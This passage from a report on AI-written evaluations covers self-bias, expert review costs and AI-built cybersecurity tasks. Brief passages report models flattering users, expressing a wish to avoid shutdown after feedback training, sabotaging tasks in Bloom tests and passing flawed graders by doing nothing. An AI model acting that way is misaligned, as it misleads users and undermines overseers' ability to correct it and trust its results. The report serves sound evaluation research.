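In Yuan and colleagues' remedy, the models that write the tests pool their lists of topics and reword one another's questions. Each model then sees the others' answers before it settles the answer key. Finally, the system merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test, and recalculates the weights until they stop changing. Across all the settings they tried, this cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

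The figures for mathematics show which steps did the work.

| Version of the test | Average self-bias |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.121 |
| With shared topics, rewording and corrected answers | 0.100 |
| With the tests also merged equally | 0.022 |
| With weighted merging | 0.014 |

Merging accounts for most of the improvement. Correcting the answers, which should have removed the main cause, lowered the bias only to 0.111 when used alone, probably because few answers changed. As graded by o3-mini, the share of correct answers in the keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

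In a test drawn equally from seven models, each model wrote only a seventh of the questions, so its advantage is smaller. The answer key still contains errors, but each model gains from some and loses from others. This makes the ranking fairer, which is a good reason to use several models, but it does little for an evaluator who wants an upper bound on a successor's ability. If 89% of the key is correct, a successor that answered every question correctly would score 89%, and the evaluator would count the other 11% as failures. Further checks by models would help less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated.

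### When the writer also marks the answers

Some tasks have no answer that a program can check, so a model has to mark the responses. If the same model also wrote the tasks, it could favour itself in both the writing and the marking. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, studied this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, mainly using translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, translated all three sets, and marked the translations of the set it had written.

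The table shows each model's average rank as a translator, where lower is better. Tied models evidently share the better rank, which is why every average is below 2.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked itself first. Gemini and GPT-4.1 both ranked Claude last, while Claude's own test put it well ahead. The measure of bias is the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the others give it. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2, or −0.55, and a more negative value means more self-preference. The measure can't show which model translates best, because the other two models may also be biased.

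Xu and colleagues tested the models' writing and marking separately. To test writing, they had the models supply the texts and used MetricX-QE, an unrelated scoring program, to mark the translations. To test marking, they used texts from a collection written by people.

| Job done by the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Marking only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
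| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models showed more bias when they both wrote and marked the test than when they only wrote it, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less bias than when they only marked it. This second comparison is loose because the marking-only figures come from different texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and marking compound, but only Claude's results look as if one added to the other. The safer conclusion is that marking matters at least as much as writing, and that an evaluator should use an independent grader.

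The writing bias seems to come from repetitiveness. The instructions asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts were still more like one another than like the other models' texts. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrases, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini's translation skips the repetition and finishes the sentence normally. Gemini cleaned up its own texts this way slightly more often than the other models did, which would raise its score on its own test.

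More varied texts reduced the bias somewhat. From each set of 200, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 texts most alike, the 50 least alike, and 50 at random. With independent marking, the bias went from −0.24 with the most alike texts to −0.17 with the least alike for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to +0.05 for Claude. An evaluator would gain less, because the realistic alternative is to pick texts at random, and the least alike texts improved on the random ones by only 0.04 to 0.10. When the models also marked the translations, GPT-4.1's bias hardly changed.

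The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English. On English prompts for a chatbot, Gemini and Claude showed almost none, although GPT-4.1 still had a bias of −0.21. Most dangerous-capability tasks are in English or code, so this is fairly reassuring. But the underlying problem was that the models were writing about something they knew poorly, which could also happen in English, for example with an obscure industrial control system.

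### Whether strong solvers write good tests

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators can choose a good test writer by picking the model with the best test scores. The researchers scored models as test designers, starting from summaries of the topics and terms in existing tests of computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Six models wrote questions from these summaries, with two more taking part for one test, and a panel of 10 to 12 models answered them. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed the quality checks.

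*BenchBench* rates designers by the share of their questions that the checks reject and by how well the rest separate strong models from weak ones. The second measure, called discrimination, is the correlation between passing a question and doing well on the other questions. It is near zero if strong and weak models pass equally often, and negative if weak models pass more often.

| Designer | Average discrimination | Rejected questions |
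| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.301 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.213 | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 10.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.189 | 14.1% |

Strong solvers were only slightly more likely to be strong designers. The rank correlation was about 0.37, lower than in the puzzle tournament or the mathematics contest. At most eight models played both roles, so the exact figure is unreliable, but there were clear exceptions. On the English computer science test, the Llama models were the weakest at answering questions written by others, yet Llama 4 Maverick's questions ranked second among the eight designers for discrimination.

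Designers with more rejected questions also tended to have lower discrimination among their surviving questions (correlation −0.62), which suggests that some of the questions' apparent difficulty came from ambiguity. Valid questions can also be uninformative. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) describes a test by GPT-4.1-mini so easy that every model scored close to 100%. An evaluator should therefore try several generators on a small batch before choosing one.

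The results give little sign of general favouritism between models from the same company. On the English computer science test, six of the eight families did better on questions written by their own family, but by no more than 2.6 percentage points. Claude did 9.1 points worse on questions it wrote. These raw differences have the flaw that the invented table illustrates. Claude's questions were about three points harder than average for the whole panel, which explains perhaps a third of its gap.

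### What a score table can't show

Gaps in a model's knowledge can leave gaps in the test it writes, which is a different problem from the test favouring that model. Suppose the three invented models write tests for a course with ten topics, and all three miss the tenth. Every number in their rows of the table would stay the same however good or bad the models are at that topic. A human-written test might expose the gap, but only if the people who wrote it thought of the topic and someone compared the scores topic by topic.

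Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, writes that automated attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from models now find more vulnerabilities than human testers do on standard safety tests, but only among harms that the developers listed in advance. Any tester who works from that list will miss harms that aren't on it. Gaikwad found that prompts in other languages brought out harms in a current open model that English tests had missed.

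Tests written by people have gaps too. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses concepts represented inside a small language model to list what a test covers. The method found no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring in MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, and a manual search confirmed this. An evaluator could use the same method on a machine-written test, although the method can't list a concept that the small model never learned. A generator can also fill gaps that people leave. For example, *UniCode* combines programming techniques that human problem-setters rarely put together, such as game theory and text processing.

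A useful experiment would compare the topics in a model-written test with those in a human-written test of the same subject. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) came close to this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. Researchers often judged that the machine-written questions followed the guidelines better than the human-written ones, but most models scored higher on them. Gill and colleagues suspect that the human writers were more creative, and they leave comparing the topics covered to future work.

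Questions written with AI help may stay closer to their source material. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) paired 24 of an instructor's 32 course questions with counterparts written with a language model's help. The counterparts resembled the textbook more than the instructor's questions did. For five of the remaining questions, many attempts produced nothing of similar quality, and time ran out for the other three. The study is small, but it suggests that a generator might miss questions that draw on an expert's experience rather than on the written course.

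The clearest measurements of coverage come from creative tasks. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. They defined coverage as

coverage = human responses with a close match among the model's responses / all human responses

If people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, to lasso cows, as a swing and as a belt, a model that suggests only lassoing cattle and making a swing covers three of the four responses, because lassoing cattle matches both of the first two. A second group of people covered about 89% of the first group's responses on every task. Five small open models averaged 35% on suggesting uses, 39% on the word lists and 47% on the fan fiction, although more than 94% of what they wrote fell within the human range. They missed unusual responses most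 often.

Making the models' output more random raised coverage to between 50% and 55%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Combining models gave diminishing returns, and the whole pool still covered less than one equal-sized group of people. The pool's shortfall is the most worrying result for evaluators, because pooling had nearly eliminated self-bias. Pooling cancels errors that differ between models, but it can't supply an idea that none of them has. The percentages shouldn't be applied to hacking or biology, where the models are much stronger and the goal isn't to be original, but the pattern is still a reason to have people write at least part of a test.

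Checking a test against a list of topics wouldn't fully solve the problem. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared small programs that people and models wrote to catch bugs in software. Both sets ran almost the same share of the code, about 85%. But a test can run a faulty line without checking the result that would reveal the fault. Similarly, a hacking test could include a question on every stage of an intrusion and still omit the step that decides whether the intrusion succeeds.

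### What a successor inherits

Developers may train a new model partly on text that its predecessor wrote, and successive models usually share much of their other training data. A successor could therefore pick up its predecessor's habits and do unusually well on tests the predecessor wrote. None of the experiments described above tests this directly. A direct test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the predecessor's outputs and one without, and comparing their scores on the predecessor's test and on independent tests.

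Two of the studies happen to include newer models from the company that made the generator. In *UniCode*, GPT-5 passed 67.7% of the problems written by o4-mini and 72.5% of those written by DeepSeek-R1. Its lead over o4-mini was slightly smaller on o4-mini's problems than on DeepSeek-R1's, so there is no sign that GPT-5 gained from a test written by an older OpenAI model.

By contrast, Gill and colleagues' results on negation fit the pattern expected from inherited bias. Their strictest measure requires a model to answer the same question correctly for four versions of a passage. On this measure, Llama 3.3 came first of five models on the human-written test, with 51%, and last on GPT-4 Turbo's version, with 36%. The three OpenAI models took the top three places on GPT-4 Turbo's version. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3-mini, were newer than GPT-4 Turbo and scored about ten points higher on its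 version than on the human-written test. But the percentages imply only about 44 sets of passages, so changes of this size could be chance, and the test on quantities shows no such pattern in its main scores. Neither study reports how much training data the models shared.

Errors in the answer key threaten an inability argument more than familiar material does. A successor that does well on its predecessor's test because the material is familiar looks more dangerous than it is, which could waste an evaluator's time or delay a release but wouldn't provide false reassurance. If the answer key contains errors, a successor gains marks by repeating its predecessor's mistakes, and one that has stopped making them loses marks and looks less capable than it is.

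Omissions are the most serious flaw in these tests. Leaving out a method of attack does little harm if the successor has inherited its predecessor's weaknesses, because then neither model knows the method. It is dangerous if the successor has learned the method from new data, while the predecessor didn't know it and so never wrote a task about it. Evaluators can reduce that risk by drawing tasks from models trained on different data and from people who know recent attacks, and by looking for topics that appear in the successor's new training data but not in the test.

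## What experts found when they judged AI-written tests

People who build evaluations can judge whether a test is worth giving, which a table of scores can't show. In one part of the capability update METR published in November 2026, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

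The same summary also says, more favorably, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This and the harsher verdict could both be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run. But the summary doesn't define the bar or make clear whether the harsher verdict covers the newest models' designs. The safest reading is that the designs improved over the year without becoming useful. Kinniment and colleagues likewise report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

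It also matters how many designs the researchers read, which the summary leaves out. If none of *n* designs is useful, the highest true rate of useful designs that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 designs this is 26%, and for 100 it is 3%. Finding no useful designs in a small batch therefore wouldn't rule out the method, because one good idea from every four quickly produced drafts would still be very useful to an evaluator.

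The models struggle with design despite their general technical skill. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models can complete checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the people METR tested. In June, METR had given Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Designing an evaluation consists largely of such choices. In the GPU task, for example, a designer who measures speed but forgets to compare the output with the original will reward a program that is fast but wrong. Mythos 5 was a different model doing a different task, so its mistakes only suggest what may have gone wrong with the designs.

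METR's result counts most against the ambitious version of the method, where a model decides both what to test and how. An evaluator who already knows which skill matters and wants 50 more tasks like an existing one is asking the model for much less. The exercise was about automating AI research, so a model might do better or worse at designing tests of hacking or biology.

Another METR exercise bears on whether models could do the reviewing. Models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans, Newsroom America reports. METR (2026) had also included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 in September. Judging an argument isn't the same as judging a hacking exercise, but both require deciding whether something that looks plausible is sound, without a program to check the answer.

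Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He also said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that such tasks often differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once. OpenAI, for example, reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite, but those tasks were both more difficult and harder to verify, and people disagree about what the gap means.

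Models may soon get better at designing tests, but they may improve faster at everything else, which would leave evaluators with the same shortage of tests. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at verifiable tasks than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the new model could fully automate AI research.

### Why earlier model-written tests did better

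People have rated AI-written tests much more highly when the tests measured tendencies. The best-known example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic. They used language models to write 154 sets of questions, covering personality, political views, flattery of the user and attitudes to being shut down.

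In the simplest version, a model writes statements that someone with a given trait would agree or disagree with, and a model then filters out any that don't seem to fit. A set about agreeableness might include "I try to be kind to people I have just met", with "yes" recorded as the agreeable answer. More complicated sets took several rounds of writing and filtering. Crowd workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the recorded answers, sometimes more often than for comparable human-written sets.

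The questions also showed that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, and that training on human feedback made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

Some later criticism concerned how far such findings generalise. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran the flattery questions on OpenAI models that had not been trained as assistants. Perez and colleagues had found the tendency to flatter even in Anthropic's models at that stage, but nostalgebraist didn't find it in OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) called the use of models to write evaluations an "ouroboros", after the snake that eats its own tail, and noted that people still had to verify the results. The tests are also limited because most of their questions ask what a model would do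 or prefer, and its answer may not match how it behaves when it has tools and a job to finish.

Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025, tests behaviour more directly. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as sabotaging a long task. One stage works out what the behaviour would look like, and another invents situations that might bring it out. The tool then runs the target model through those situations, with another model simulating the user and any software tools. A judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic said tests of four behaviours, run on 16 models, took only a few days to devise and produce.

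Anthropic ran Bloom on ten models that it had deliberately given odd habits, and the scores separated nine of them from a normal model. For the tenth, a manual check found that the normal model had the habit about as often. Staff also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. These results are good, but they measure whether Bloom detects a known habit and scores it as a person would. Experts didn't rate how well the situations were designed as tests, as METR's researchers did.

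Tests of tendencies are also much easier to write than dangerous-capability evaluations. They need no reference solution, and nobody has to show that a situation that looks impossible can be solved. One clear transcript of a model sabotaging its user's work is informative even if the other situations were clumsy. Checking the tests also takes less expertise, since almost anyone can tell whether a statement sounds agreeable, while judging whether a network exercise can be solved takes a specialist.

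Selection makes the difference larger. A researcher keeps every question in a set about agreeableness, so if 5% of the answers are wrong at first, 5% are still wrong in the final set. But filtering a capability test for difficulty raises the share of flawed questions. Ratings like those Perez and colleagues obtained would therefore be reassuring about a capability test only if reviewers gave them after filtering.

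### What problem-setters thought

Contest problems are closer to capability tasks, because both need a correct solution, a fair grader and the right difficulty. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had models write programming problems and asked some of the world's best competitive programmers to judge them.

The system starts from an existing problem and has a model write a new one with two solutions, one efficient and one slow. As in *BenchEvolver*, it compares the two solutions to find errors, and it discards the problem if their answers differ. This removed about 27% of the drafts and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. Out of every 100 drafts, the check discarded about 10 of the 14 with wrong solutions and 17 of the 86 with correct ones. Losing those 17 is acceptable because drafts are so easy to produce, unless the check tends to discard the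 hardest problems.

Grandmasters, who rank in roughly the top 0.3% of competitors, judged some of the surviving problems good enough for a real contest. They also found that the models mostly recombined familiar ideas, and that the difficulty often came from the knowledge or programming required rather than from anything new. This matches the verdict on *BenchEvolver*'s hardened problems, whose added algorithms were all established.

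Zhou and colleagues also had models rate the problems. The most useful finding for evaluators is that the models' ratings of quality and novelty had almost no correlation with the experts'. Comparing two programs catches wrong answers, but there is no similar check for whether a problem is worth setting. A model asked to choose the best ten of 100 correct drafts might do little better than chance.

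*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (Shah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a model to list the skills needed for an existing set of competition problems, and then to write questions that each required two of those skills, chosen at random. Human annotators checked and edited the questions. Models' success rates on the finished set were close to the square of their rates on the original, as one would expect if each question required the model to succeed twice. A model that solved 80% of the original problems would solve about 64% of the new ones. The method made the questions harder, but it took people to make them good, and a model that solved 95% of the original problems would still solve about 90% of the new ones.

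### How often experts get it wrong

Experts make mistakes in their own tests, so the fair comparison is with the flaws in tests that people wrote. The rates vary enormously.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had reviewers check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test whose questions students had collected largely from existing exams. They estimated that 6.5% of the questions in the whole test contained an error. Among the virology questions they analysed, 57% did, which is a concern for anyone who plans to test models on dangerous biology.

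Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions contributed by academics. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, checked the test's chemistry and biology answers against published research, using an AI agent to search the literature and human experts to check a sample. It estimated that 29% of the answers conflicted with the evidence. The test's makers later put the figure for these subjects and health at about 18%. Both rates are much higher than MMLU's overall error rate, partly because of how the test was built. The makers accepted only questions that leading models failed, which selects for broken questions as well as hard ones. They also told reviewers that they didn't have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

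SWE-bench began as a collection of software repairs drawn automatically from public projects. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of its problems, with three developers judging each one. The review filtered out 68%, mostly because of unclear instructions or tests that could reject correct repairs. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified. The review took 5,097 judgements, or about ten for each problem kept, which is a rare measure of how much work checking takes in practice. OpenAI's later audit showed that many flaws remained among the hardest problems.

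Reviewers of tasks for AI agents have to examine the computer environment as well as the question. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the forerunner of the customer-service test that Keren and colleagues hardened. In some of those tasks the right response is to refuse the customer's request, so leaving the database unchanged counts as success. Steunebrink (2026) writes in *How to Create a Benchmark* that audits often find such flaws, including incomplete graders and test software that a model can exploit.

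An expert's wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the question is flawed. For *GPQA*, a set of graduate-level science questions, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists answer questions written by others in the same field. The specialists got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers set aside cases in which they later recognised a clear mistake of their own. The remaining wrong answers could come from bad questions or from further mistakes by the specialists. Reviewers who only try to solve a task will therefore reject some sound ones, but if they read the reference solution first, they may be too easily persuaded by it.

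### How many hours the checking takes

The amount of expert work depends mainly on how many of the drafts that reach the reviewer are sound. If a share *q* is sound and each review takes *c* hours, the time needed to find *n* sound tasks is

hours = nc / q

In the earlier example, 31% of the drafts that passed the filter were sound. To get 50 sound tasks, specialists would have to review about 161 of these drafts. Assuming four hours per review, that would take 644 hours, or 16 working weeks for one person. The table shows the same calculation for the other cases in that example.

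| Impossible drafts | Sound drafts the model fails | Reviews for 50 sound tasks | Hours in total | Hours per sound task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 161 | 644 | 13 |
| 2% | 5% | 70 | 282 | 6 |
| 10% | 1% | 606 | 2,422 | 48 |
| 2% | 1% | 152 | 608 | 12 |

If 10% of the drafts are impossible and the filtering model improves from failing 5% of sound drafts to failing 1%, reviewers must check almost four times as many failed drafts to find each sound one. The number of checks per sound draft therefore grows as models improve, unless the models writing the drafts become more reliable at the same pace.

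Hardening existing tasks seems to work better than filtering new drafts. Reviewers approved 64 of the 90 problems in *BenchEvolver*'s larger set. At that rate, getting 50 approved tasks would take about 70 reviews, or 281 hours. Contest problems are probably quicker to check than realistic intrusions, but starting from a working solution evidently saves reviewers a lot of time.

The four hours allowed for rejecting a flawed draft is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. Some drafts have a missing file or a contradiction that a specialist would spot in minutes. If each of the 111 flawed drafts in the main example took one hour to reject, the total would fall from 644 hours to 311. But an impossible task can also be the slowest to judge, because a specialist who can't find a solution has to decide whether none exists or whether finding one would take another day.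 Without a working reference solution, checking a 32-hour task could take longer than 32 hours.

Reviewers also let some flawed tasks through. If a specialist accepts every sound draft and 10% of the flawed ones, the finished test has 50 sound tasks and 11 flawed ones, so 18% of its tasks are flawed. If a second specialist with the same error rate reviews only those 61 tasks, and makes mistakes independently of the first, about one flawed task remains. The second review adds 244 hours, for a total of 888. The flaws left in SWE-bench Verified suggest that the assumption of independence is optimistic.

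### Reviewing compared with writing

Writing a task from scratch costs more than reviewing one, but a reviewer must review several drafts for each task kept. METR once offered to pay outsiders for new tasks, and its announcement, *Bounty*, gives an example payment of $4,500, including a 50% bonus, for a task on its priority list that models were unlikely to have memorised. The 13 hours of review per sound task in the main example cost about $3,900 at $300 an hour, roughly the rate implied by Chan's estimate.

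The human-written task needs a review too. If that also takes four hours, the task costs about $5,700 in total, and the AI-written task is about a third cheaper. With the stricter filter in the table's third row, the review alone costs $14,500 per task, and paying people to write the tasks would be much cheaper. These figures are rough because METR was probably buying easier tasks than evaluators need now, and harder tasks cost more to write and check.

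The general condition is easier to rely on than the dollar amounts. If people need *W* hours to write a task, and a share *h* of their tasks is sound, AI drafting saves expert time when

c / q < (W + c) / h

If MMLU's overall error rate is a guide, *h* is about 0.94. In the main example, AI drafting then saves time if a specialist would need more than about eight hours to write a task. In the worst case in the table, the threshold is about 41 hours. AI drafting is therefore most likely to save labour on long, elaborate tasks, provided that review time doesn't grow as fast as writing time.

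Prices for simpler tests have risen quickly. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, the essay containing Chan's estimate, says many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA had cost $100,000. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so each one cost a little over $220, less than an hour of a specialist's time at the rate used here. Chan's 3,200 hours for timing people on 50 long tasks is about five times the 644 hours of review. Checking is therefore the smaller expense for an evaluator who wants difficulty measured in human hours, but most of the cost for one who relies on pass rates instead.

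### Giving reviewers less to do

One way to cut the work is to remove flawed drafts before a specialist sees them. In the main example, a check by two models of the kind Gorbett and colleagues tested would raise the share of sound drafts from 31% to 78%. If the models approve every sound draft, specialists would then need about 64 reviews, or 258 hours, to find 50 sound tasks, which is 60% fewer than the 161 reviews needed without the check. If the models rejected half of the sound drafts, specialists would still need only 79 reviews, and the evaluator could easily replace the lost drafts.

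*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a statistical method for finding flawed questions in tests that many models have already taken. In the best case, 84% of the questions the method flagged were flawed. This is a great improvement on reading every question, but a new test has no record of answers to analyse.

Models can also help people while they review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and on naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its criticism to the human version 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. An imaginary bug can lead a test-writer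 to throw out a sound task or spend an hour checking it, so a person working with the model is probably better than either one alone. However, the study measured bugs in short programs, and a model that is good at finding those may not help decide whether an exercise resembles a real attack.

Steunebrink argues that domain experts should write or at least specify the tasks. An expert who only specifies a task could set out at the start what the solver must do, what counts as success and which shortcuts to block, then leave the model to build the files and the grader. Steunebrink also recommends testing a grader on control submissions, whose quality the evaluator already knows. The easiest control to run is an agent that does nothing, which would have immediately revealed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks.

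*Benchmarking Real Work* proposes that experts check AI-written tests based on jobs they have just finished. Before starting a real job, a software engineer saves a copy of the project and a rough description of the goal. After the engineer finishes, a model turns these into precise instructions and criteria for judging an attempt. The job is then known to be possible, and the engineer can check the criteria or grade an attempt far faster than a stranger could. The proposal is meant for work that is hard to grade automatically, which existing test suites mostly leave out.

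It has not yet shown how much time this saves. It also suits ordinary software work better than dangerous capabilities, because few people's jobs involve breaking into hospital systems, and nobody should grow pathogens to supply material for a test. Professional penetration testers, who attack networks with the owners' permission, come closest to doing such work, but their clients would have to agree to let a model see the records.

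## AI-built tasks in cybersecurity and biology

Few companies would share records of attacks on their networks, but there is a lot of public material for building cybersecurity tests. Software makers disclose flaws after fixing them, and competition organisers publish old hacking problems. Models can help turn both into working tasks. A program can then run an attack and check whether it succeeds, which is much better evidence than a second model's opinion. Answers in biology can rarely be checked so quickly, and people building biology tests have relied far more on human authors.

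### Old competition problems

In a capture-the-flag competition, players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Old problems are hard to reuse because they need particular software versions and a correctly configured server. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 658 problems from 50 competitions in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. Their tool, CTF-Forge, has the model DeepSeek-V3 write the configuration files that rebuild each problem in a container, a sealed-off software environment. An expert can take up to an hour to do this for one problem, while CTF-Forge averaged half a second, presumably because it built many at once.

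A script then checks that each container starts and that any service inside it responds on the expected network port. The team ran CTF-Forge three times on the whole collection, and 650 of the 658 problems passed every time. They also tested a tenth of the tasks by hand.

The high yield shows that the containers run, but not that a player can still reach the flag. A server can respond normally but lack a file that the attack needs. DeepSeek-V3 and another open model, Qwen3-Coder, captured the flag in only 274 of the 658 problems over repeated attempts, even with hints for some of them from players' published solutions. Those 274 clearly work, but the automatic check doesn't show whether the other 384 are broken or just hard.

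Some of the failures probably came from faulty setups. When the researchers varied details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts, the number of problems that DeepSeek-V3 solved at least once in four attempts rose from 156 to 217. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the models exploring more, but they add that a new configuration can also avoid the builder model's mistakes. Broken problems do little harm in CTF-Dojo, which exists to train models and keeps only successful attempts, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model's failure on a broken problem would count as evidence of safety.

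*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo accepts an attempt because it produced the flag, without examining how the model got it. A model that happened to find the flag in a stray file would get the same credit as one that broke the program's defences.

### From a disclosed flaw to a working task

Real software flaws are harder to turn into test tasks than competition problems, because nobody designed them to be reproduced. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 38,201 entries in a public database of such flaws. Only 4,836 had enough documentation, and 898 of those were suitable for an automatic check. A group of AI agents then tried to build a task from each of the 898.

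The agents work in sequence. One gets the old, vulnerable version of the software to compile. Another finds or writes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. A third prepares a patch for the flaw, which serves as the reference solution when the task is to repair the software. A manager agent reviews each stage and sends poor work back.

The check relies on sanitizers, which detect illegal uses of memory in a running program. The proof of concept must trigger the expected warning before the patch is applied and none afterward. This is much stricter than checking that a server starts, because a task passes only if the attack worked during the check.

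The stages succeeded 81.7%, 39.4% and 69.2% of the time. Since each depends on the one before, the overall yield is

0.817 × 0.394 × 0.692 = 0.223

or 200 tasks from 898 candidates. Lee and colleagues give an average cost of $0.87. If that is the cost of each attempt, each finished task cost about $3.90, because the successes have to pay for the failures.

Two of the researchers, each with more than five years of security experience, then inspected all 200 tasks. They removed fixes that had leaked into the bug reports, since a model could have copied them, and compared the agents' patches with the official ones. In 17 cases the patch didn't apply or didn't work on the chosen version of the software, so they found another version. Even if the inspection took only half an hour per task, it would cost $30,000 at $300 an hour, compared with less than $800 for the agents.

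The process also favours flaws that are easy to reproduce. The agents built tasks from 21 of 34 flaws in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, but only 2 of 48 in the much larger PHP. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor PHP result to the program's size and complexity. An evaluator would particularly want to keep such hard cases, so the circularity objection has some force here. If a report has no working proof of concept, the builder has to find the attack itself, and any flaw it can't exploit is left out of the test.

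A newer version, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this problem by accepting only reports that already contain a proof of concept and a fix. The agents rebuild the old software and confirm that the attack works, then the evaluator withholds the attack from the target model. The agents can therefore build tasks from attacks they could not have devised themselves. This produced 344 tasks from the Linux kernel and two browser engines, the programs that run a web page's code. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 58% of them.

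### Agents that build a stand-in

Building was much less reliable with the models of 2025. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) screened 20 agent systems and tested the best three, each with three models, on 80 recently disclosed flaws in web software. People had already built a working environment and attack for each flaw, so all 80 were reproducible.

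| Stage | Best success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Setting up the software | 38.8% |
| Writing an attack that runs without errors | 70.0% |
| Writing an attack that triggers the flaw | 21.3% |
| The whole process, one attempt | 13.8% |
| The whole process, best of three attempts | 22.5% |

The first three rows come from separate exercises in which people supplied the results of the earlier stages. The gap between 70% and 21% matters most for evaluators, because it shows that a script running without errors proves little. The best combination of agent and model reproduced most of the flaws in code libraries, which need little setup, but none of the flaws that involved a database. The researchers also barred the agents from using a browser, which made some of the software hard to log in to. These figures are too old to show what current agents can do, but the stages where the agents failed are still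 the ones to check.

In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several Claude agents to turn disclosed security flaws into repair tasks. To compare the agents' work with that of experts, they first had the agents rebuild 215 tasks that experts had already made. About 95% of the agents' fixes passed the experts' tests, and about 96% of the experts' fixes passed the agents' tests, excluding cases where the agents' tests were stricter. The agents took 48 minutes per flaw on average, whereas experts report spending 5 to 24 hours.

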